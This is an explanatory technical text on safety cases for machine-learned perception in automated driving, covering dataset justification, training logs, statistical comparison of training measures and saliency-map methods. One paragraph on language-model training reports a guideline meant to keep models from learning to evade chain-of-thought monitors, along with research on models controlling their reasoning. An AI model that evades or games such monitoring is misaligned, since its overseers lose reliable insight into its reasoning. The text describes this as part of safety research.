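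Hawkins chooses YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of object detectors, because developers have used it successfully for perception in automated driving. This precedent shows that the technology is plausible for the task, but not that YOLO can detect a stop sign 80 metres away in 95 per cent of frames, which is the capability that needs justifying. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, explains that safety engineers can rely less on proven designs here than usual because there is little field experience with neural networks and they fail in new ways. Hawkins also reports that detectors such as YOLO are known to generalise poorly in open-world settings like this one. The entry would be stronger if it named the version, the earlier task, the distances involved and the failures that developers found. SMIRK's developers used precedent somewhat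 better. They chose the YOLOv5s variant based on its supplier's published speed and accuracy figures, then checked that it was feasible in their own set-up.

The starting weights come from a perception system for an autonomous truck. The reason is that the driving scenes are alike, so the old weights should be close to the ones the new network needs, and training should take less time without compromising the safety requirements. The time saving is plausible but has little to do with safety. Similarity alone can't establish that the safety requirements aren't compromised. A truck's camera may sit well above a car's and capture signs from another angle. If the truck's developers had few images of snow, the new network might start with a weakness in snow that wouldn't show in an average score.

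Thomas and Conrad describe a comparable limit in railways, where engineers may argue that a system is safe by comparing it with a similar one already in service. If driverless metros are the reference for driverless trains, only some of their safety objectives carry over, because the metros run in a protected environment. For the truck weights, the team could train a second network from other starting weights and compare the two on distant, dirty and partly hidden signs. SMIRK's developers avoided the question by starting from scratch.

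Two training techniques are meant to counter YOLO's poor generalisation. Image mix-up blends pairs of training images, so a blended image might show a faint stop sign over a different street. A learning-rate schedule changes the step size during training, usually from large to small. In Hawkins's example, the developers record the improvements they observe, and an assessor can check these measured gains more easily than any other type of reason given. But Hawkins gives no figures, and a gain during training on German images would be weak evidence about open-world driving. Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example, add that a team combining techniques in a new way must show that the combination still works as expected.

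The developers then train many candidate networks, keep those that meet the requirements, and choose one for its trade-off between missed signs and false detections. They look for a Pareto-optimal candidate, meaning that no other candidate is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Suppose candidate A misses the sign in 3 per cent of frames and reports a false one in 0.8 per cent, while the rates are 4 and 0.5 per cent for B, and 4.5 and 0.9 per cent for C. The developers reject C because A is better on both measures. A and B are both Pareto-optimal, so this criterion doesn't determine which of them to choose.

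Hawkins rightly settles this by asking what a missed sign and a false detection would each do to the vehicle. An assessor needs to see the answer as well as which model was chosen. If the team considers a miss three times as serious as a false detection, A scores 3 × 3 + 0.8 = 9.8 and B scores 3 × 4 + 0.5 = 12.5, so A is better because its score is lower. B would be better only if the team considered false detections more than about 3.3 times as serious as misses. The choice may also depend on where the vehicle drives. In an AMLAS example, five models are all acceptable but each is best at recognising a different class of object, so the preferred model could change between country roads and towns.

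### German images for British roads

The images present a more basic problem than the network does, because the vehicle is for UK roads and the images are from German ones. The dataset has about 52,000 images, covering 43 classes of sign. One data requirement is that the images show only signs found on UK roads, so the team searches for images of signs that don't apply in the UK and removes them.

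That satisfies the requirement as written, because the requirement only restricts what the images may contain. A dataset of only stop signs would also satisfy it. The German images don't show British signs that don't exist in Germany, and deleting other images can't add them. For instance, the British give-way sign carries the words "GIVE WAY", whereas the German one is a plain triangle.

Checking another requirement should have exposed the gap, because the dataset must have an equal number of samples for every sign defined in the UK's 2016 traffic sign regulations. But the team checks balance only among the classes it already has. It merges some rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs, which makes the existing classes more even but adds no British signs. An assessor would find the problem by going through the signs in the regulations and checking how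 many images the dataset has of each.

For stop signs, the German images are easier to defend, since both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP". The surroundings still differ. British traffic drives on the left, so signs tend to appear on the other side of the image, and a network trained in Germany has not been trained to distinguish a sign from a red British pillar box. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* similarly states that images for pedestrian detection should include the kinds of street furniture found in the countries where the vehicle will drive.

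The remaining justifications for the data also need more support:

- Camera: the recording camera differs from the vehicle's, but has comparable performance and the same resolution. The same resolution doesn't make signs the same size in the image. A lens with half the focal length would make each one half as tall.
- Weather: there are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. It inspects a random sample. People can judge whether the rain looks real, but not whether it affects the network as real rain does. If the team also used the same fog model for its verification images, the test could not reveal a difference between artificial and real fog.
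- Test split: the team sets aside 20 per cent of the images in each class for internal testing. If some of them are successive pictures of the same sign, near-copies could end up on both sides of the split. SMIRK's developers kept all frames of a sequence together when they divided training from validation images.

The team could collect British images of the missing signs, or exclude those signs from the network's task and tell the vehicle's designers. Either way, it would then need a test on British roads. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective as an open question.

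### How records fail

People are good at finding reasons for what they have already done. A developer might halve the resolution to save time, see acceptable results and then write "half resolution is sufficient for the task". The developer may believe it, but an assessor can't tell from the entry that nobody made a prediction beforehand. If the log is kept in a version-control system, which stores every change to a file with its date, the assessor can check that the expected effect and the pass mark were recorded before the result. SMIRK's developers report that they set their IoU threshold at 0.5 after team discussions, supported by visualisations. That is candid, but it doesn't establish whether they had already seen results, or what would have happened at 0.6.

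A success after 30 attempts is weaker evidence than a success on the first, because more attempts give more chances to pass by luck, just as one of ten useless measures is fairly likely to pass a test. But teams tend to leave failed runs out of the log because they seem irrelevant to the final network. An assessor can check for this by comparing the log with the usage records of the training computers. If these show 140 runs and the log contains 12, the team has to account for the other 128. Records of failed runs also help developers, because it is rarely obvious what to change when a network fails a test, and AMLAS recommends checking the log for clues.

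Test data lose their value when developers use them to make choices. Suppose 50 candidate networks all have a true detection rate of 95 per cent, and the team tests each on 400 signs. If their errors were independent, the highest score would probably be about 97 per cent through luck alone. Candidates tested on the same images tend to make some of the same errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but the highest score would still be too high to serve as an estimate of that network's performance.

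AMLAS deals with this by separating the data into three sets. Developers build the network with the development data and compare candidates on internal test data. People outside the development team then check the chosen network on verification data that the developers have never seen. The developers must not see this data because they can always find a network that handles a particular image correctly but is no better at avoiding the wider class of failures the image belongs to. If the network fails verification and the developers learn which images caused the failure, the team needs new verification images for the next attempt.

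SMIRK's developers followed this separation closely. Engineers from a different company led the verification, and the verification images showed three simulated people absent from the development data: a child, a businesswoman and a construction worker. The later test of the whole braking system was less strict, because four of its 25 pedestrian scenarios used the simulated businessman from the development data. Those scenarios can still reveal faults in the radar logic or the brakes, but they are weak evidence that the detector recognises unfamiliar people.

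A record can also become wrong before the car goes on sale, often because the network has been compressed. In the traffic sign example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library than the one used for training, and the conversion stores the weights less precisely. With 8 bits, a weight can take only 256 values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.383 becomes about 0.380. One such change is harmless, but millions of them could lower the confidence score for a pedestrian from 0.45 to 0.44. SMIRK's threshold is 0.448, so it would then reject the detection. Paterson and colleagues therefore have the team rerun the verification on the vehicle's own hardware. The developers also need to recheck the confidence threshold, because they chose it for the network before compression.

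### Using the safety case to make decisions

Many of these failures occur because the team writes the argument after it has built the network. Thomas and Conrad propose developing the safety case alongside the network and using it to guide the design. They observe that most arguments about a neural network are uncertain to some degree. If a team estimates how uncertain each one is, it can see how much confidence the whole argument deserves and where further work would help most.

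Suppose the braking car's detector has found the pedestrian in all of 10,000 test encounters in daylight and all of 200 at dusk. Dividing 3 by the number of encounters gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 0.03 per cent in daylight and 1.5 per cent at dusk. The team should therefore spend its next month of testing at dusk. The detection scores alone would not show this need, because both are 100 per cent.

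The same reasoning applies to the product. Thomas and Conrad expect that a single machine-learned component will usually reach only a low level of safety integrity, and that the architecture will have to supply the rest, for instance through a conventional component that checks the network's output or a second, dissimilar network. A team that writes its argument early may discover that no affordable test could support a claim of 1 miss in 10,000 at dusk for the camera alone, and can then add a thermal camera while the car's design is still open. If it discovers this after two years of training, it will be tempted to count misses more generously.

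Thomas and Conrad base their argument for this approach on a review of the field and don't report a project in which an unfinished safety case changed a design. The approach also has a risk, because the design that is easiest to argue for isn't always the safest. A team might keep an old network with a long list of precedents rather than adopt a new one that misses fewer children. The log would at least show this if the team entered the new network under "alternatives" and recorded its test results.

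## Showing that a training measure had the claimed effect

Suppose the braking car's log states that the team added 10,000 darkened daytime images to the training set and that the network now misses fewer people at dusk. That entry combines three claims, and each needs its own support:

1. The team applied the measure, so the network really did receive darkened images during training.
2. The measure changed the network by more than the usual difference between one training run and the next.
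3. The change reduces a named risk, here the risk that the car doesn't brake for a critical pedestrian at dusk.

The first claim needs checking because many training programs rescale every image to a standard brightness before passing it to the network. If the team darkens the images before that step, the rescaling undoes most of the darkening, and the log records a measure that had almost no effect. An engineer can rule this out by saving a few hundred images as they enter the network and looking at them.

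Records and inspections of this kind can settle the first claim. The other two need an experiment, and the second can be true without the third. For example, the new network may detect more people at dusk, but only on distant pavements.

### Training with and without the measure

The team trains some networks with the darkened images and some without, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results. Other differences between the two groups can easily creep in:

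- Amount of training: if the team adds 10,000 images to an existing 40,000 and still makes ten passes through the data, the network processes 500,000 images instead of 400,000. The longer training alone could explain a gain. The comparison networks should therefore get 10,000 undarkened copies of the same images.
- Tuning: if the developers try 20 step sizes with the measure and only one without it, they are comparing a tuned network with an untuned one.
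- False alarms: a network that reports people more readily will find more of them. The team should set each network's confidence threshold on separate images, so that all the networks produce false alarms at the same rate.

Before training starts, the team writes down which metric it will use to judge success and the smallest improvement that would justify the training measure. For the braking car, the metric could be the share of dusk encounters with critical pedestrians in which the detector breaks its contract. The team also lists where the training measure might make detection worse, such as in daylight or for children, and how much deterioration it would accept there.

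### From 50 misses to 30

Suppose the test contains 500 critical pedestrians, each from a separate encounter at dusk. A network trained without the darkened images misses 50 of them, and one trained with the images misses 30. Both networks process the same encounters, so the team can compare their results pedestrian by pedestrian.

| | Found with the measure | Missed with the measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
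| Found without the measure | 435 | 15 | 450 |
| Missed without the measure | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 470 | 30 | 500 |

The new network recovered 35 people and newly missed 15. McNemar's test uses only these 50 people, on whom the two networks disagree. If the networks were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other. The test statistic is

(35 − 15)² / (35 + 15) = 8

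If the networks were equally good, a value of 8 or more would occur about once in 200 such comparisons (p ≈ 0.005). The miss rate fell by 4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 6.7).

This is good evidence that the second network is better than the first on pedestrians like these. It does not show whether the darkened images made it better, because the team trained only one network of each kind. Training usually involves chance, for instance in the order of the images, so repeating it with the same data and settings gives a different network. Testing on more pedestrians would only measure the difference between these two networks more precisely.

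Suppose the team now trains five networks of each kind. The networks trained without the darkened images miss 50, 41, 33, 46 and 38 people, and those trained with them miss 30, 42, 35, 44 and 37. The averages are 41.6 and 37.6, and the difference of 4 is about as large as its standard error, so the measure may have had no effect. The first comparison happened to pair the worst network of one group with the best of the other.

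The result would be much stronger if the five networks with the measure missed 30, 29, 32, 27 and 31, because each would then miss fewer than every network without it. If the measure made no difference, the chance of such a complete separation would be 1 in 252. With three networks in each group it would be 1 in 20, so three runs per group are barely enough even when the groups separate completely.

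Repeated runs show the measure's average effect, but the car will contain only one of these networks, so the team still needs a final test of the one it selects. The team should also look at who the newly missed people are. If 10 of the 15 are children, while only 4 of the 35 recovered people are, the measure has increased the danger to children even though the network misses 20 fewer people overall. Twenty wheelchair users would be too few to rule out similar harm to that group.

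### A loss that gives critical pedestrians more weight

A team can also change the loss function, so that a critical pedestrian counts for more than one on a distant pavement. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, start from the focal loss, which many detectors use to reduce the influence of examples that the network already handles well:

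focal loss = −*α* (1 − *p*)^*γ* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, *α* is a constant, and *γ*, usually 2, determines how strongly the loss discounts easy examples. The safety-adapted version lowers the exponent for critical pedestrians:

safety-adapted loss = −*α* (1 − *p*)^(*γ* − *κ*) log *p*

The criticality score *κ* lies between 0 and 1 and combines a collision score, *κ*c, with a distance score, *κ*d:

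*κ* = (2*κ*c + *κ*d) / 3

*κ*c = 1 − (*t* / *t*max)²

*κ*d = 1 − (*d* / *d*max)²

The distance to the pedestrian is *d*, and *t* is the earliest time at which the car and the pedestrian could collide. To find *t*, Lyssenko and colleagues calculate all the positions each could reach, however unlikely, and take the first moment when the two sets overlap. The collision score counts double because it takes motion into account. The distance score covers slow traffic, where a car moving at walking pace has a long time to collision even with someone standing just ahead, but may accelerate.

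Suppose a person is 20 metres away and could collide with the car in 1.6 seconds. If the limits are 40 metres and 4 seconds, the distance score is 0.75, the collision score is 0.84, and *κ* is 0.81. If the network gives this person a probability of 0.6 and *α* is 0.25, the loss slightly more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.043.

The formula has much less effect on a person whom the network almost completely overlooks. At a probability of 0.1, the loss rises by only 9 per cent. Training depends on the slope of the loss, which is about 6 per cent smaller than before at 0.1 but 59 per cent larger at 0.6. The adapted loss should therefore mainly help with critical pedestrians whom the network already partly recognises. A team could check this by looking up the probabilities that the old network gave to the people whom only the new one detected.

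Lyssenko and colleagues tested the loss with two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. They trained both first on nuImages, a public set of driving images, and then for about four passes on front-camera images from the related nuScenes dataset. They computed the criticality scores from recorded positions, speeds and maps, which are needed only during training. They classed people within 20 metres as critical if they could collide with the car in less than 1.7 seconds and as "potentially critical" if they had more time. Everyone else was non-critical.

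The experiment includes a well-chosen extra comparison, with *γ* set to 1 for every example, which shows whether a gain comes from the criticality scores or simply from a lower exponent. The numbers of people in the table can be calculated from the published recall.

| Detector and loss | Critical pedestrians found, of 159 | Recall, critical | Recall, potentially critical | Recall, non-critical | Precision |
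|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, *γ* = 2 | 140 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.441 | 0.782 |
| RetinaNet, *γ* = 1 | 143 | 0.899 | 0.775 | 0.411 | 0.830 |
| RetinaNet, safety-adapted | 144 | 0.906 | 0.803 | 0.433 | 0.778 |
| FCOS, *γ* = 2 | 146 | 0.918 | 0.879 | 0.649 | 0.316 |
| FCOS, *γ* = 1 | 132 | 0.830 | 0.796 | 0.535 | 0.320 |
| FCOS, safety-adapted | 151 | 0.950 | 0.878 | 0.644 | 0.322 |

The adapted loss raised recall on critical pedestrians by 2.5 percentage points for RetinaNet and 3.2 for FCOS compared with the standard loss. Precision hardly changed, so the gain did not come from reporting people indiscriminately. When the exponent was lowered for everyone, FCOS detected 14 fewer critical pedestrians, which suggests that the criticality scores matter, but with RetinaNet the adapted loss detected only one more than the lower exponent did.

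The gains over the standard loss are four people for RetinaNet and five for FCOS. Lyssenko and colleagues report only totals, not how many people each network recovered and newly missed, but even the most favourable split would not be conclusive. If FCOS recovered five people and lost none, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625. If RetinaNet recovered four and lost none, the p-value would be 0.125. Both detectors improved, which is encouraging, but they were tested on the same 159 people, and Lyssenko and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

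They also checked whether FCOS had merely become better at finding people who were easy to see. Recall in the critical zone rose at all four visibility levels in the dataset. The total gain was five people, so FCOS found one more person at three of the levels and two more at the fourth.

Detection got slightly worse for people outside the critical zone. If the non-critical recall covers all of the roughly 6,300 people in that group, RetinaNet missed about 50 more of them and FCOS about 30 more. A safety team might well accept this trade-off if its definition of "critical" is right. For FCOS, average precision also fell on the largest boxes, which mostly belong to people close to the camera. It dropped from 0.615 to 0.594, a larger loss than the "< 1.0%" that Lyssenko and colleagues give for overall performance. On medium-sized boxes, average precision rose by 4.7 percentage points for FCOS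 and 6.2 for RetinaNet.

False detections have no recorded position in three dimensions, so Lyssenko and colleagues could not calculate precision separately for the critical zone. For the braking car, a false detection directly ahead matters far more than one beside the road. About two thirds of FCOS's detections were false.

A further experiment tested the distance and collision parts of the criticality score separately. FCOS found 151 critical pedestrians with the distance score alone, as many as with the full formula, though its precision fell from 0.322 to 0.291. It found 147 with the collision score alone. RetinaNet did best with the collision score, finding 146, but its precision fell from 0.778 to 0.741. Lyssenko and colleagues conclude that, depending on the model, distance may be a reasonable substitute. A log entry that credited FCOS's gain to the predicted collision times would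 therefore claim more than these results support.

A team would need to clear up some details before using these results in a safety case. The non-critical recall of RetinaNet with the adapted loss is 0.433 in the main results and 0.492 in the experiment on the separate scores, although most of the other figures for that network match. Lyssenko and colleagues also used the same validation images to decide when to stop training and to report the results.

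The braking car's team could reasonably add the adapted loss to its catalogue of candidate measures and run its own comparison. Suppose it expects the loss to recover 5 per cent of critical pedestrians and newly miss 1.8 per cent, a net gain like the one for FCOS. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference between two networks at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the team would need about 520 critical pedestrians, more than three times as many as nuScenes's validation images contain.

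### Augmentation and consistent outputs

Augmentation means training on altered copies of images, such as the darkened pictures. AugMix, a method designed for image classifiers, produces more varied copies and can add a penalty when the network's output changes from one copy to another. It is a candidate measure against instability.

The program puts an image through several short chains of random alterations, such as a small rotation or a reduction in the number of colours. It averages the results with random weights and blends that average with the original. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, and three chains change it to 60, 120 and 90. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 81. A blend of 40 per cent original and 60 per cent average gives 88.6. Because part of the original remains, the picture usually stays recognisable. For a pedestrian detector, the team has to either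 leave out alterations that move people in the image or move the boxes marking those people to match.

For the consistency loss, the network processes the original and two blended copies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the three outputs disagree. It is 0.137 if they give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that a region contains a pedestrian, but only 0.001 if they give 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86. Training adds a multiple of this divergence to the ordinary loss.

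Consistency alone can be dangerous. A network that gives a person a probability of 0.1 in all three images misses the person every time, but its divergence is 0, so it receives no consistency penalty. Only the ordinary loss discourages this. The team should therefore test the measure by counting the critical pedestrians missed in rain, blur or camera noise. If the team measured only how often the output stays the same, a network that consistently misses people would score well.

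The experiment needs at least three groups of networks: one without the measure, one with the blended images only, and one with the consistency loss as well. Otherwise the team can't tell whether the consistency loss adds anything. Processing three versions of each image takes roughly three times as much computation, so the team should be free to train the first group for longer. The test should also include disturbances that the team didn't use in training, such as fog generated by a different program.

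Augmentation can greatly improve pedestrian detection, as it did in the retraining experiments by Pavlitskaya and colleagues. To attribute such an improvement to augmentation in a safety case, a team would need to compare the network with one retrained for just as long on unaltered images.

### What the haze test shows about training

The traffic sign example by Hawkins includes a robustness test that a reader could mistake for evidence about training. The team adds increasing levels of haze to the verification images to simulate fog and find the level at which the network fails its requirement. They use DeepCert, a method developed for image classifiers that provides evidence from both tests and formal verification. Formal verification is mathematical proof about how a network behaves over a range of inputs. The selected network, Model 3b, maintains the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level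 of 0.5.

This result describes how Model 3b performs but does not show what caused that performance. The developers had used image mix-up, a learning-rate schedule, artificial fog images and network weights from a truck, and had selected the network partly for its robustness. Any of these choices could explain the result, or the network might have worked in haze without them.

To attribute the result to the fog images, the team would have to run the same test on networks trained without them. Suppose five such networks drop below an mAP of 0.9 at haze levels between 0.25 and 0.35, and five trained with the fog images do so between 0.45 and 0.55. The team would then have measured an effect of the fog images, at least on artificial haze. The verification set also contains combinations that experts consider particularly difficult, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Comparing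 the two groups on those images would show whether the fog images still help when several difficulties occur together.

The third claim, about risk, requires linking the haze scale to real fog on the road. The robustness requirement covers four conditions, which are no fog, low fog, medium fog and high fog. Someone has to establish which of these a haze level of 0.5 represents, preferably by comparing the artificial images with photographs taken at a known visibility in metres.

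### Training that enforces concepts

Developers can also try to influence what the network represents internally. For the braking car, this would support the part of the argument on faulty internal logic, where the team claims that the detector represents heads and legs (claim 2.1) and makes correct inferences from them (claim 2.2).

One approach is to have annotators outline heads, torsos and legs in some of the training images. The developers attach a small extra output to an inner layer of the network, and this output has to predict the outlines. Training then reduces

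total loss = detection loss + *λ* × body-part loss

where *λ* sets the importance of the body parts. With a detection loss of 0.40, a body-part loss of 0.60 and *λ* at 0.5, the total is 0.70. The network can lower this total by representing legs more clearly, even if its detections don't improve.

The formula doesn't force the later layers to use the legs. The network could represent legs perfectly and still report a person because there is a traffic light overhead. The extra loss can therefore support claim 2.1 but not claim 2.2.

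A stricter design passes only the predicted body parts to the final layers, as the eye-disease system discussed by Ward and Habli passes on a map of tissue types. The final layers have no direct access to the traffic light, but the body-part predictions can still carry information about it. If the network predicts legs with a value of 0.97 near traffic lights and 0.93 elsewhere, the final layers can learn to use the difference. This design may also do worse with people whose legs are hidden behind a parked car.

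Two comparison groups of networks help to isolate the effect of the concepts. Outlining body parts takes time, so one group should train on ordinary boxes that took annotators the same number of hours to draw. The other should train on body-part outlines shuffled between images, which keeps the extra loss but removes its connection to the real body parts. If the networks with shuffled outlines improve just as much, the concepts did not cause the improvement.

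The team can then use a concept model to check whether legs are easier to locate in the networks with the real outlines. It can edit the test images to find out whether the detector uses the legs. Suppose the team removes the traffic lights above 200 pedestrians. The ordinary networks then stop detecting an average of 24 of the pedestrians, and the networks with enforced concepts stop detecting 9. That supports the claim that the detector depends less on traffic lights. If the networks with enforced concepts also miss 14 of 100 people with hidden legs, compared with 6 before, the team has exchanged one insufficiency for another and has to work out which would cause more collisions.

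### A training practice for language models

Developers of large language models have started to make safety claims about training too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a guideline that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out step by step, so that the model does not learn to evade monitors that read it. This practice supports a claim that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring, which is narrower than a claim that the model behaves safely. The article reports no comparison of models trained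 with and without the practice. Related research gives mixed support for the claim about monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reported that models had little control over what they write in their chains of thought. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase that control, and described its measures as imperfect proxies for how well the reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Such evaluations can show whether a particular model's reasoning is still informative, but showing that this is because graders could not see the reasoning would require a second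 training run in which they could.

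## Explaining detections with heatmaps and breakdowns of test results

Comparing groups of trained networks can show that training on darkened images reduced misses at dusk. The team developing the braking car has also claimed that its detector responds to people rather than to their usual surroundings. Supporting that claim requires evidence of which parts of an image the network relies on, which the comparison doesn't provide. Developers often look for such evidence in heatmaps. Each heatmap explains one output for one image, so the team also needs a way to study thousands of images together.

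### How the methods work

Every heatmap method takes one number from the network's output, such as its confidence that an image contains a pedestrian, and estimates how much each pixel or region of the image contributed to it.

Some methods use gradients, the rates at which the score would change if something earlier in the network changed slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply this to the last convolutional layer. That layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids whose values indicate where in the image the layer found a learned pattern. The program computes how fast the score rises with each value in feature map *A*ₖ and averages these rates over the grid to get a weight *α*ₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

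heatmap value in cell (*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A cell where their values are 0 and 4 gets −0.8, which becomes 0 in the heatmap. The grids in some of the original networks had only 14 by 14 cells, which may be too coarse to separate a man's head from a traffic light just above it.

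A gradient can mislead where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, as if the input had nothing to do with the output. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the way from a neutral baseline image *x*′, usually a black one, to the real image *x*:

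attribution of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. However, a pixel that is black in the image has the same value in a black baseline, so its attribution is 0 even if the network relies on it heavily. A heatmap for the woman in the dark coat could therefore leave out most of the coat.

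Relevance propagation works backwards from the score, layer by layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* defines it by a conservation rule, under which the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total. A neuron *k* with relevance *R*ₖ passes it to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. A contribution is the feeding neuron's activation *a* times the connecting weight *w*:

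relevance passed from *k* to *i* = *R*ₖ × *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ / Σₕ *a*ₕ*w*ₕₖ

If *R*ₖ is 0.8 and three neurons contribute 3, 2 and −1, they receive 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2. Many other ways of dividing the relevance would also conserve it, and some produce meaningless maps. Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different maps for two networks whose outputs are identical for every possible image.

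Masking methods don't need access to the inside of the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of the image and record the score each time. The importance of a pixel is the average score of the masked images in which it remains visible:

importance of pixel *λ* ≈ (1 / *pN*) × Σᵢ *f*(image under mask *i*) × *M*ᵢ(*λ*)

Here *N* is the number of masks, *p* is the probability that a mask leaves a given pixel visible, and *M*ᵢ(*λ*) is 1 if mask *i* leaves pixel *λ* visible and 0 if it hides the pixel. Sharp edges in a mask could confuse the network, so the program draws a small random grid, enlarges it smoothly and shifts it by a random distance. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, describes RISE's ability to work on any vision model as its main advantage. An assessor could run RISE on a supplier's detector without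 seeing the weights.

### Explaining one box among many

All of these methods were designed for classifiers, which give one set of class scores for a whole image. A detector returns many boxes, and a developer wants to explain one of them. Hiding part of the image may lower that box's confidence score, move the box or produce a different one nearby. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) therefore treats RISE as an explanation of a detected object's class but not of its position.

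Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE to detectors and called the result D-RISE. The developer specifies a target box. For each masked image, the program compares every box that the detector proposes with the target:

similarity = IoU × class similarity × objectness

Class similarity measures how closely the two sets of class probabilities agree, and objectness is the network's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. The highest similarity becomes the score for that mask.

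Suppose the target is a man below a traffic light, and the image has only four regions: his upper body, his legs, the traffic light and empty road. Each of six masks leaves two regions visible. When these are his upper body and the traffic light, the detector proposes two boxes. One has an IoU of 0.89, a class similarity of 1 and an objectness of 0.9, which multiply to give a similarity of 0.80. The other is badly placed and has a similarity of 0.10. The mask's score is the higher of the two, 0.80.

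| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Upper body and legs | 0.70 |
| Upper body and traffic light | 0.80 |
| Upper body and road | 0.40 |
| Legs and traffic light | 0.50 |
| Legs and road | 0.10 |
| Traffic light and road | 0.30 |

Each region is visible under three masks. The average score under those masks is 0.63 for the upper body, 0.53 for the traffic light, 0.43 for the legs and 0.27 for the road, so the traffic light matters more to this detection than the man's legs. Only the differences between regions are informative. The road's 0.27 doesn't mean that the road helps, because every mask that leaves it visible also leaves a more useful region visible.

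Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks for most of their heatmaps, and each image took about 70 seconds with the YOLOv3 detector. This is far too slow for a moving car but acceptable in testing, where 1,000 images would take about 19 hours.

A heatmap can be made for any box, including one that an annotator drew around a person the detector missed. For a missed backpack, the map marked the straps, so the network had apparently picked up relevant features but lost the object in a later step, such as the removal of overlapping boxes. If a map marks nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the features. This distinction would help the braking car's team, because more dusk images might help the network learn missing features but would not fix a fault in a later step.

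### What a heatmap can support

Heatmaps are most useful as evidence against a claim. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors used ski poles to find skis and a tap to find a sink. If a heatmap for the braking car highlights a traffic light, and hiding the light lowers the detection score, then in that image the detector did not rely only on the person.

A plausible heatmap gives much weaker support. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses and found that it relied on faces and hairstyles. Anyone who checked only that the heatmap highlighted the person would have approved the classifier, even though it had learned a gender stereotype. A heatmap shows where the evidence is in the image, but not how the network used it. It can also understate the importance of a cue when another cue would be enough on its own. If either a traffic light or a zebra crossing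 is enough to produce a detection, hiding one of them changes little.

| Claim | What a heatmap can contribute |
|---|---|
| The traffic light contributed to this detection. | Good support, if the method has passed its own tests and hiding the light lowers the score. |
| The detector often relies on traffic lights. | Some support, if the team makes maps for many images and chooses the images beforehand. |
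| The detector does not rely on the background. | Weak support, because the method may overlook a cue. |
| The detector recognises heads and legs. | Little support; the team needs methods that look for concepts inside the network. |
| The detector misses few enough pedestrians. | None. |

The heatmap also depends on the method used to make it. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with maps made by covering patches of the image. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the regions. Most of the other methods they tried agreed even less with the patch maps. As with metrics, the team should choose a method before seeing any results.

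### Randomising the network

A map can explain a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in two ways. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also trained new networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should look different from those of one trained on the correct labels.

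Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both experiments. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular gradient method that produces sharp, attractive maps, stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions were soon unrelated to the originals, but the outline of a bird remained visible even after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. This method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so features of the input image appear in the map. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, gave results strikingly similar to some of the maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), which proposes a rival method, later reported that relevance propagation also preserved the bird's outline.

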